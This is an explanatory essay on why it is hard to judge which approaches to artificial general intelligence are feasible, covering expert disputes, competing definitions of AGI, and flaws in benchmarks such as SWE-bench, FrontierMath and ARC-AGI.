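# Why it is hard to judge which approaches to artificial general intelligence are feasible

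## What it means to say an approach to AGI is feasible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to build one, most sharply about large language models (LLMs). LLMs are neural networks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that learn to predict text and then usually go through further training. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports three positions from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that training LLMs would never lead to human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, called today's systems "nowhere near" AGI and guessed that one or two breakthroughs were missing. Dario Amodei, the chief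 executive of Anthropic, expected AI models to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

An approach is a family of designs and training methods proposed as a route to AGI. To call an approach feasible is to claim that it can reach AGI with particular resources, in a particular time, and with or without further discoveries, though people tend to leave most of these details out. An expert is somebody who can assess the technical arguments directly, as all three speakers can. A novice is anybody who cannot, whether a schoolteacher or an eminent chemist. A novice in the audience at Davos would have heard "never", "not yet" and "very soon" from three people whose qualifications he could not rank. Some of the disagreement comes from the word AGI, which has no agreed definition, as Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI*. But much of it would remain even if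 everybody adopted one definition, because "feasible" is also ambiguous.

### Three claims under one word

Somebody who calls an approach feasible may mean any of the following:

1. In principle: with some amount of computing power, data and time, however large, the approach would produce AGI.
2. Within reach: the amount it needs is one that people will actually have.
3. As it stands: it will get there with those resources and the methods already known, without further discoveries.

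Each claim includes the one above it, so the list runs from the easiest to defend to the hardest. Anyone who rejects the in-principle claim must reject all three, but someone can reject only the as-it-stands claim and still be fairly hopeful about the approach, as Hassabis is. He gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's, and people who build LLMs could try to fill the gaps he listed (learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, reasoning and planning). LeCun, who said "never", rejects all three claims. Kahn nonetheless introduces both men as experts who hold that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, before adding that LeCun went further. LeCun went much further, because he thinks a completely different approach is needed.

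Amodei's forecast leaves little time for an unknown method to appear and mature. It still does not quite claim that the current approach can reach AGI as it stands, because the head of a laboratory may expect his own staff to make the missing discovery in time.

Arguments that an approach will never reach AGI can also be too weak to support "never". At a summit in India in February 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun estimated the text on the public internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual data that reaches a child in its first four years. He concluded that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. This argument about the supply of data counts against the claim that AGI is within reach for text-only systems, but it leaves open what a model could do with a thousand times more text, or with video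 added. It also depends on a byte of text being worth the same to a learner as a byte of vision, which is doubtful because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas writers have already condensed what they put on the page. To support "never", LeCun needs his other main argument, that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. If that is right, it counts against LLMs of any size.

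Two experts can appear to contradict each other when they are answering different questions. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports one such exchange. LeCun said on a podcast in late 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is specialised, citing chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied publicly that this was "just plain incorrect" because a general system can "in theory" learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was referring to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and he holds that brains and current AI models approximate one.

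These two positions are compatible. LeCun was talking about what a brain does with the memory it has, and Hassabis about what it could do with unlimited memory. Hassabis also accepts that any practical system has to specialise to some degree, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The two men do disagree about whether LLMs are a good foundation, but the chess argument is not relevant to that question.

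Hassabis's version of the in-principle claim is also very easy to satisfy. An ordinary laptop with enough added memory approximates a Turing machine too, so it could run a program that amounts to AGI, if one exists. That does not help anyone find the program. An in-principle claim of this sort holds for so many designs that it cannot help anyone choose between them.

### The main approaches

Most of the field's effort goes into scaling LLMs, which means giving them more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the network's connections) while keeping the same basic design. The network reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the one that actually came next. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with checkable results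 such as whether a program passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. After that the parameters stay fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most confident backers of scaling. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, is more reserved. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Vinyals said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

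LeCun's alternative is a world model, a learned internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what a camera records into an abstract description and predicts the next description, whereas a generative model would predict every pixel. In his example, relayed in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, a small child knows that a pen balanced on its tip will fall, but nobody can know in which direction, so a good predictor should predict the fall and ignore the direction. To act, the system would run candidate sequences of actions through the world model, reject those that break a safety constraint, and choose the one that ends nearest the goal. LeCun left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such systems.

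The results so far are small. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen. *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, reports that LeWorldModel, a system of only 15 million parameters published in March 2026, succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, in which an agent pushes a block into position. Nobody has yet shown that the method extends to long plans or to tasks whose consequences are not physical, such as launching a product.

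Others would rely on reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written text to imitate. Richard Sutton, the best-known advocate of this approach, developed a method called temporal difference learning with Andrew Barto in the 1980s. The learner estimates how good each situation is. After every step, it moves its estimate for the situation it just left towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the new situation. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, given only the rules. However, most of life has no fixed rules or score, and gathering enough experience is hard. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven over 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, with learner drivers in Florida, who need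 50 supervised hours.

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which generates guesses, with explicit rules, logic or programs, which provide reliable inference. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for this combination for many years. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, a language model suggests extra points and lines for a geometry problem and a rule-based engine derives what follows from them. Geometry has a formal language for such an engine to use, and it is an open problem how to extend the approach to areas that don't have one.

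Hand-built cognitive architectures go further in the same direction. Researchers design the whole mind in advance, with separate modules for memory, perception, goals and decisions, usually following a psychological theory. The classic examples are Soar, begun in the early 1980s by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, and John Anderson's ACT-R. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project aims explicitly at AGI. It is hard to give such systems broad knowledge by hand. When researchers in the 1970s turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules, they could not include whatever the doctors were unable to put into words, as Transformer notes. No hand-built architecture has acquired anything like the range of knowledge that LLMs take from text.

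Brain emulation would copy an existing mind instead of designing or training a new one, as other approaches do. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out a plan to scan a brain's wiring, model how its cells behave, and run the result on a computer. In 2024 a group of laboratories published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and no one has shown that a wiring map, which omits much of the cells' chemistry, is enough to reproduce thought. Brain emulation probably has the strongest case of any approach for being possible in principle, since brains already do what AGI is supposed to do, but one of the weakest for being achievable soon.

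### Where one approach ends and another begins

The approaches overlap a good deal in practice. Companies already train LLMs by reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind, which makes the LLM Gemini, announced in 2025 that it would also build large generative models that simulate the world. LeCun would keep an LLM in his system to handle language, code and mathematics, alongside a world model for physical prediction and a third layer for goals and constraints. If that system reached AGI, supporters of LLMs and supporters of world models could both claim to have been right.

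One can define an approach to AGI by its network design, what it is trained to do, its data, or the whole assembled system, and the choice affects which approach gets credit for a result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpoge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that no outside expert had yet reviewed the proof and that Alpoge had released it only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. If the proof holds up, it is a success for LLMs when approaches are defined by network design. But the whole system looks a lot like neurosymbolic AI, because it pairs a neural network that writes formal steps with a symbolic checker, and a professional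 mathematician was also working alongside it.

This looseness lets people keep a claim despite evidence against it. Suppose an engineer connects an LLM to a search procedure and a simulator, and the combination plans well. A sceptic who claims that LLMs cannot plan can answer that the search did the planning. An enthusiast can count any successful system as an LLM if it contains one.

LeCun's statements show how hard it is to judge extensions of LLMs fairly. In the interview that 鉅亨網 summarised, he treated document retrieval, tool use and chains of self-reflection as external additions that don't change how the LLM learns. He also said that vision-language-action models, which extend LLMs to control robots, had basically failed and that they inherit the unreliability of LLMs. He therefore counts failed extensions against LLMs without giving LLMs credit for the ones that work. This is defensible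 if his criterion is how a system learns, as it seems to be. A robot model that imitates huge numbers of recorded examples learns in the way he objects to, whereas attaching a calculator to a chatbot teaches it nothing. The criterion is reasonable, but unless listeners already know it, his verdicts look as if he chose them to suit his argument.

This problem affects the as-it-stands claim most, because that claim depends on what counts as a further discovery. If somebody adds a working long-term memory to an LLM in 2028, Hassabis can call it one of his breakthroughs and an advocate of scaling can call it engineering. Fletcher and Khan would rather ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence. That is probably the better question for someone building a system, but it does not help with the original dispute. Nearly every serious candidate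 is now a combination, so the claim that "LLMs" will or will not get there no longer refers to anything definite. To make such a claim testable, the person making it has to list in advance which parts the system may include.

### Why nobody can test the claim directly

A claim that an approach to AGI is feasible is about a machine that nobody has built. Building the machine would prove the claim, but a failed attempt shows only that one system fell short, and researchers can always try a larger one. No number of failures can therefore disprove the claim that the approach could work in principle.

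Claims with dates are easier to check. Kahn reported that Amodei also predicted at Davos that AI would take over everything software developers do within twelve months, which can be checked in January 2027. LeCun said that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone, though he added that a solution might not exist by then. His forecast is about opinion, however, and researchers could lose or keep their faith in LLMs whether or not the models kept improving.

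In the meantime people argue from indirect evidence, chiefly test results, trends, theoretical arguments and expert judgement. Test results are the most concrete of these, but people still disagree about what they show. When Alpoge announced his proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that there were still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV reported the hypothesis as solved, though nobody outside had confirmed this at that date. One user fairly objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Also, self-driving systems such as Waymo's are not LLMs, and LeCun's world models have not produced a level-5 car either. The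 example is evidence against present machine learning in general and does little to favour one approach over another.

Failures are just as open to interpretation. When asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, several LLMs recommended walking, overlooking that the car has to be there. LeCun takes such answers as a sign that the models have no internal picture of physical cause and effect. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, argued in October 2026 that the falsehoods LLMs produce do not prove a lack of understanding, since people also reconstruct memories and confabulate (ABC Color, *Hinton, padre de la IA*, 2026). Hinton was talking about understanding, not AGI, but his point applies to any argument that infers a missing faculty from a mistake.

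A trend is stronger evidence than a single result, which gives scaled LLMs an advantage that is partly an accident of history. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and the field is back in an age of research. Whichever view is right, only LLMs have a long and expensive record to extrapolate from, while JEPA has a few small systems. The lack of a trend is weak evidence against a method that nobody has yet tried at scale. In 1971, judging by trends would have favoured hand-coded rules over neural networks.

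Only theoretical arguments could rule out an approach at every size, and their conclusions depend on their premises. LeCun accepts that an LLM can describe what would happen if someone took a certain action, but he denies that it has simulated anything, because he thinks it reproduces language patterns from its training data. A correct description would look the same whether or not the model had simulated the action, so his denial needs evidence other than the model's answers, such as research on its internal workings.

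The remaining evidence is expert judgement, which is the only kind most novices can use. Experts base their opinions largely on the tests, trends and arguments already described, so their agreement provides less independent confirmation than it seems to. If ten researchers become optimistic after seeing the same benchmark result, their optimism adds very little evidence beyond the result itself.

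## How the choice of definition changes the verdict

Experts who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted the main definitions by what they count as an achievement and found several incompatible answers, including performing tasks well, replacing human workers and learning efficiently. Forecasts also depend on the definition, and surveyed experts move their dates by decades when the wording of the question changes. To judge a claim that an approach will or won't reach AGI, readers need to know which definition the speaker is using.

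### Definitions based on what a system can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. Proving that a system qualifies would mean showing that it does most jobs better than the people who hold them, with little supervision. OpenAI did not say how to count jobs or how much supervision is too much. The definition also measures performance at paid work, which can differ from intelligence. A machine may displace workers because it is cheaper, even if it understands less than they do, and one that matched people at every mental task might still be unable to do a lot of paid work because it could not do physical work.

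*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale. It rates a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Performance runs from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "competent" (the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Autonomy has its own scale. The paper classes the language models of the time as "Emerging AGI" and says "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by the term. It describes what a suitable set of tests would look like but doesn't supply one, so two careful evaluators could still put the same system at different levels.

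*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did specify the tests. Its 33 authors include Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The paper counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The tasks resemble those in human tests, such as recalling a story from the day before or working out which flat shape folds into a cube.

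| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The totals depend heavily on weighting the domains equally. Reynolds (2025) objected in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get nine points for speed, although it is doubtful that something that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning each counted for 20% of the total and the other six domains split the rest, GPT-5 would score 79%. If the total were the score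 in the weakest domain, GPT-5 would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings are reasonable, and recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores because a single total can hide a severe weakness.

Hendrycks and colleagues also decline to count workarounds as abilities. They think developers create an illusion of generality when they make up for a model's missing long-term memory with very long inputs or a search tool. Someone judging the whole system would be more generous, since a person who keeps good notes can do a job that demands a good memory. The dispute over what counts as part of an approach therefore also affects whether a machine meets the definition.

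### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that made no reference to human beings. They proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ that a computer could simulate

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from the history of what has happened so far.
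- μ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. A game, a puzzle or a job can all be environments.
- V(μ, π) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment over time, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it.
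- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment whose program is 30 bits longer counts about a billionth as much.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's example of an environment is a game in which an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time, and one that always guesses two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent does best by noticing this and changing its guess. An agent's score under the formula therefore depends on its ability to learn as well as its existing skill.

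The formula does not give a threshold at which AGI begins, and nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but they acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

A deeper objection concerns the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages usually does little harm, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. The switch therefore changes K by at most a constant, and a system that only predicts sequences makes at most a constant number of extra errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that agents have no such guarantee.

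Leike and Hutter's proof starts from any policy that a computer can carry out, even pressing the same key for ever. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets nearly all the weight in the score. An agent that only ever presses one key can now score close to the highest possible, while an agent that tries another key to see what happens gets almost nothing. They also show that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, can score close to the minimum on an unfavourable reference machine. Hutter helped to invent the measure, but he and Leike call it "entirely subjective".

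A defender can reply that such machines are contrived, and that an ordinary programming language would give sensible rankings. Leike and Hutter partly agree. They describe another machine in their paper as unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, and they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. But nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, and concludes that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine.

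The objection weakens the claim that the measure is objective more than the claim that it is useful. Researchers could agree on an ordinary machine in advance and compare agents on it, although the scores would then partly reflect their choice of machine. Another criticism would apply even if everyone accepted that machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as the reason for the weights. Without that justification, it is hard to see why a simple game should count a billion times more than a complicated one.

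### Learning efficiency

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it by adding training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50,000, the quicker learner is more intelligent by this definition. A developer would have to demonstrate human-like efficiency on tasks that the system had not been prepared for, and Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles as an attempt to test this. Critics can object that success might show only an aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

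Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, extends the objection about reference machines to Chollet's formal definition, because it also uses Kolmogorov complexity. He argues that no one can measure the intelligence of software by itself, because success also depends on the hardware that carries out its decisions and the environment that determines the result. He prefers to assess the system and its environment together, and he sets the bar for AGI at adapting as generally as a human scientist. By that standard, a system would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, which is a lot more than most definitions require.

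### Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. The most prominent academic claim of this kind in 2026 came from Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work on philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, they concluded that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too".

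Chen and colleagues reasoned from examples, including children, average adults, Einstein and imaginary aliens, instead of stipulating a definition. They argued that people count as generally intelligent despite being bad at many things, so a machine should not have to be good at everything either. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises their standard as requiring breadth and depth, but not perfection or universality. They also hold that intelligence does not require autonomy. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter does require it, so somebody could accept everything in the *Nature* comment and still deny that AGI in OpenAI's sense has arrived.

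Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that impressive performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues had redefined what AGI historically meant. That charge is hard to settle because the term never had one meaning. A survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence alone. Chen and colleagues complained of sceptics who concede each success but always predict failure at the next step. This complaint does not apply to Marcus as a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, where he had committed to a fixed list of abilities a few months earlier.

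People also disagree about whether behaviour is enough. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what a system does and not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism could accept every test score and still deny that the machine thinks, so further tests would not change that person's mind.

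LeCun's denial rests on a different argument, that human intelligence is itself specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, sets out this argument. On this view, matching a human being would not make any machine AGI, however capable it was. Chen and colleagues considered the view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The view is separate from LeCun's claim that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, which is about what those systems can do.

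### One model under four definitions

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is no longer at the frontier, but it is a useful example because Hendrycks and colleagues scored its abilities in detail. The table shows how the verdict on those same abilities changes with the definition of AGI.

| Definition | What it requires | Relevant facts about GPT-5 | Is GPT-5 AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's; no autonomy | Full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing; 9 out of 10 for knowledge | Yes, on a natural reading |
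| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy; better than people at most valuable work | No long-term memory storage; no demonstration that it outperforms workers in most jobs | Not shown |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Half marks for finding hidden rules; none for adapting to feedback | Probably not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult in all ten domains | 57% overall, with zero for memory storage | No |

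Someone who answers yes and someone who answers no may agree on the memory score but disagree about whether it matters. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the memory gap to amnesia and treat it as disqualifying. A supporter of the *Nature* comment could answer that people with severe amnesia still have general intelligence. That is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but an employer would struggle to give most jobs to somebody who forgot each day's work overnight.

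The definition also determines what an approach still has to achieve. If Chen and colleagues are right, scaling LLMs has already produced AGI, so the approach is feasible. Under the ten-domain definition, its feasibility depends largely on whether developers can give a model lasting memory, one of the gaps Hassabis listed. Two people may therefore agree about the technology but disagree about whether LLMs need another breakthrough.

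### Replacing the term or fixing the rules

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. They add that vague goals let researchers decide after an experiment what it was supposed to show, and that commercial incentives can make a goal popular even if it lacks scientific merit. They cite OpenAI's economic definition as an example, because it reduces complicated social and scientific choices to a measure of market value. They want the field to pursue many specific goals instead, and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

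Replacing AGI with a set of narrower goals would make feasibility claims easier to test. Unlike most claims about AGI, the claim that an LLM-based system can manage a pharmacy's stock for a year without help has a clear success condition. But governments and investors also want to know whether a single system could take over most intellectual work, and they can't learn that from a collection of narrow goals.

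Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they can do and can also fill gaps where people are incapable. They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they think the speed of learning new tasks is a clear measure. That speed can be measured once somebody has chosen the tasks, but "important" is about as vague a criterion for choosing them as "economically valuable". They also conclude that their goal favours world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data. LeCun, one of the authors, has spent years promoting both. A definition that favours one author's preferred approach is an awkward basis for judging between approaches, though that does not make the definition wrong.

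Aguilera Briones would keep the rival definitions and set rules for using them. Anyone planning to announce AGI should first state the definition, the people with whom the machine is being compared, the set of tasks and the method for certifying the result. They should also disclose who wrote the definition, who profits from a positive verdict and who may revise the test. Aguilera Briones tried the method on the claim that generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support the claim only under a definition based on task performance. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so whether independent evaluators would agree is still unknown. The rules are still more helpful for judging a feasibility claim than a new name for AGI would be, because they expose a convenient change of definition, but they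 cannot determine which definition is best.

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a lot of money at stake in who would certify AGI. From 2019, their partnership distinguished between pre-AGI and post-AGI technology. Willison recounts a report by The Information that their 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. This definition was easier to check than the one in OpenAI's charter, but as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

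In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A positive verdict would have ended the companies' revenue-share agreement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Without one, those rights would have lasted until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give their criteria, and in February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged.

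The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred that the clause tying the deal to a verdict on AGI had been dropped, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

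## What benchmark results can and cannot show about an approach

Whichever definition of AGI people adopt, they need tests to measure how close a system comes to it. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures how one system did on one set of tasks, but people often treat it as evidence for or against a whole approach.

Suppose a company builds a system with an unusual design, and it scores 80% on a reasoning benchmark. Before anyone can conclude that the design is a promising route to AGI, the benchmark has to measure reasoning, its answer key has to be right, and the answers must not have been in the training data. The score also must not depend too much on the software around the model, and the unusual design has to be the reason the system did well.

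### Whether a test measures the right ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts as reviewers. For each benchmark, they distinguished the ability, the task that stands in for it and the scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It does this with grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the key. A model might score well because it reasons or because it has learned the usual patterns of school problems, and the score alone doesn't show which.

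Most of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Taking questions from a convenient source can also make results misleading. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it does not show how a model would handle larger numbers.

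Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. This omission matters most for short benchmarks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 43 problems, its score will typically fall between about 35% and 65%, so a five-point lead over another model could easily be luck.

The review's percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also covers conference papers, many on specialised topics, whereas public arguments about AGI rely on a few famous benchmarks, which have had serious problems too.

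### Remembered answers and wrong questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. Since the projects are public, a model's training data may include the original fixes, an issue known as contamination.

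OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports strong evidence that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce human-written fixes or exact details of problem descriptions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix when given only the problem's identification number. These results do not show how much of the models' scores came from memory.

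Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Many tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

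The faulty problems in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Near 84%, a higher score is as likely to come from remembering the answers as from programming better. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

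Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes, so faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

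Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination, but it also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for developing FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

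Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed similar. It reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems rose from about 35% to 72.5%. These figures are second-hand, and the two scores may come from slightly different set-ups. If they are roughly right, anyone who used the old score to argue that LLMs fail at most research-level mathematics was relying on a faulty answer key, but the old scores were still adequate for identifying the best model.

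### ARC-AGI, a test meant to resist LLMs

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 so that memorization would be of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules depend on basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry. Every puzzle has a different rule and only a handful of examples, so a system can't look up the answer or find the pattern by processing huge amounts of data, which is what LLMs are best at. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns, which is how he defines intelligence.

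AI systems did poorly on the test for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest scored around 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs grew enormously over the same period but made little progress on the test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. One of the main new techniques was test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 did remarkably well on a hidden set of the puzzles soon afterwards. OpenAI had trained o3 to work through a problem at length before answering.

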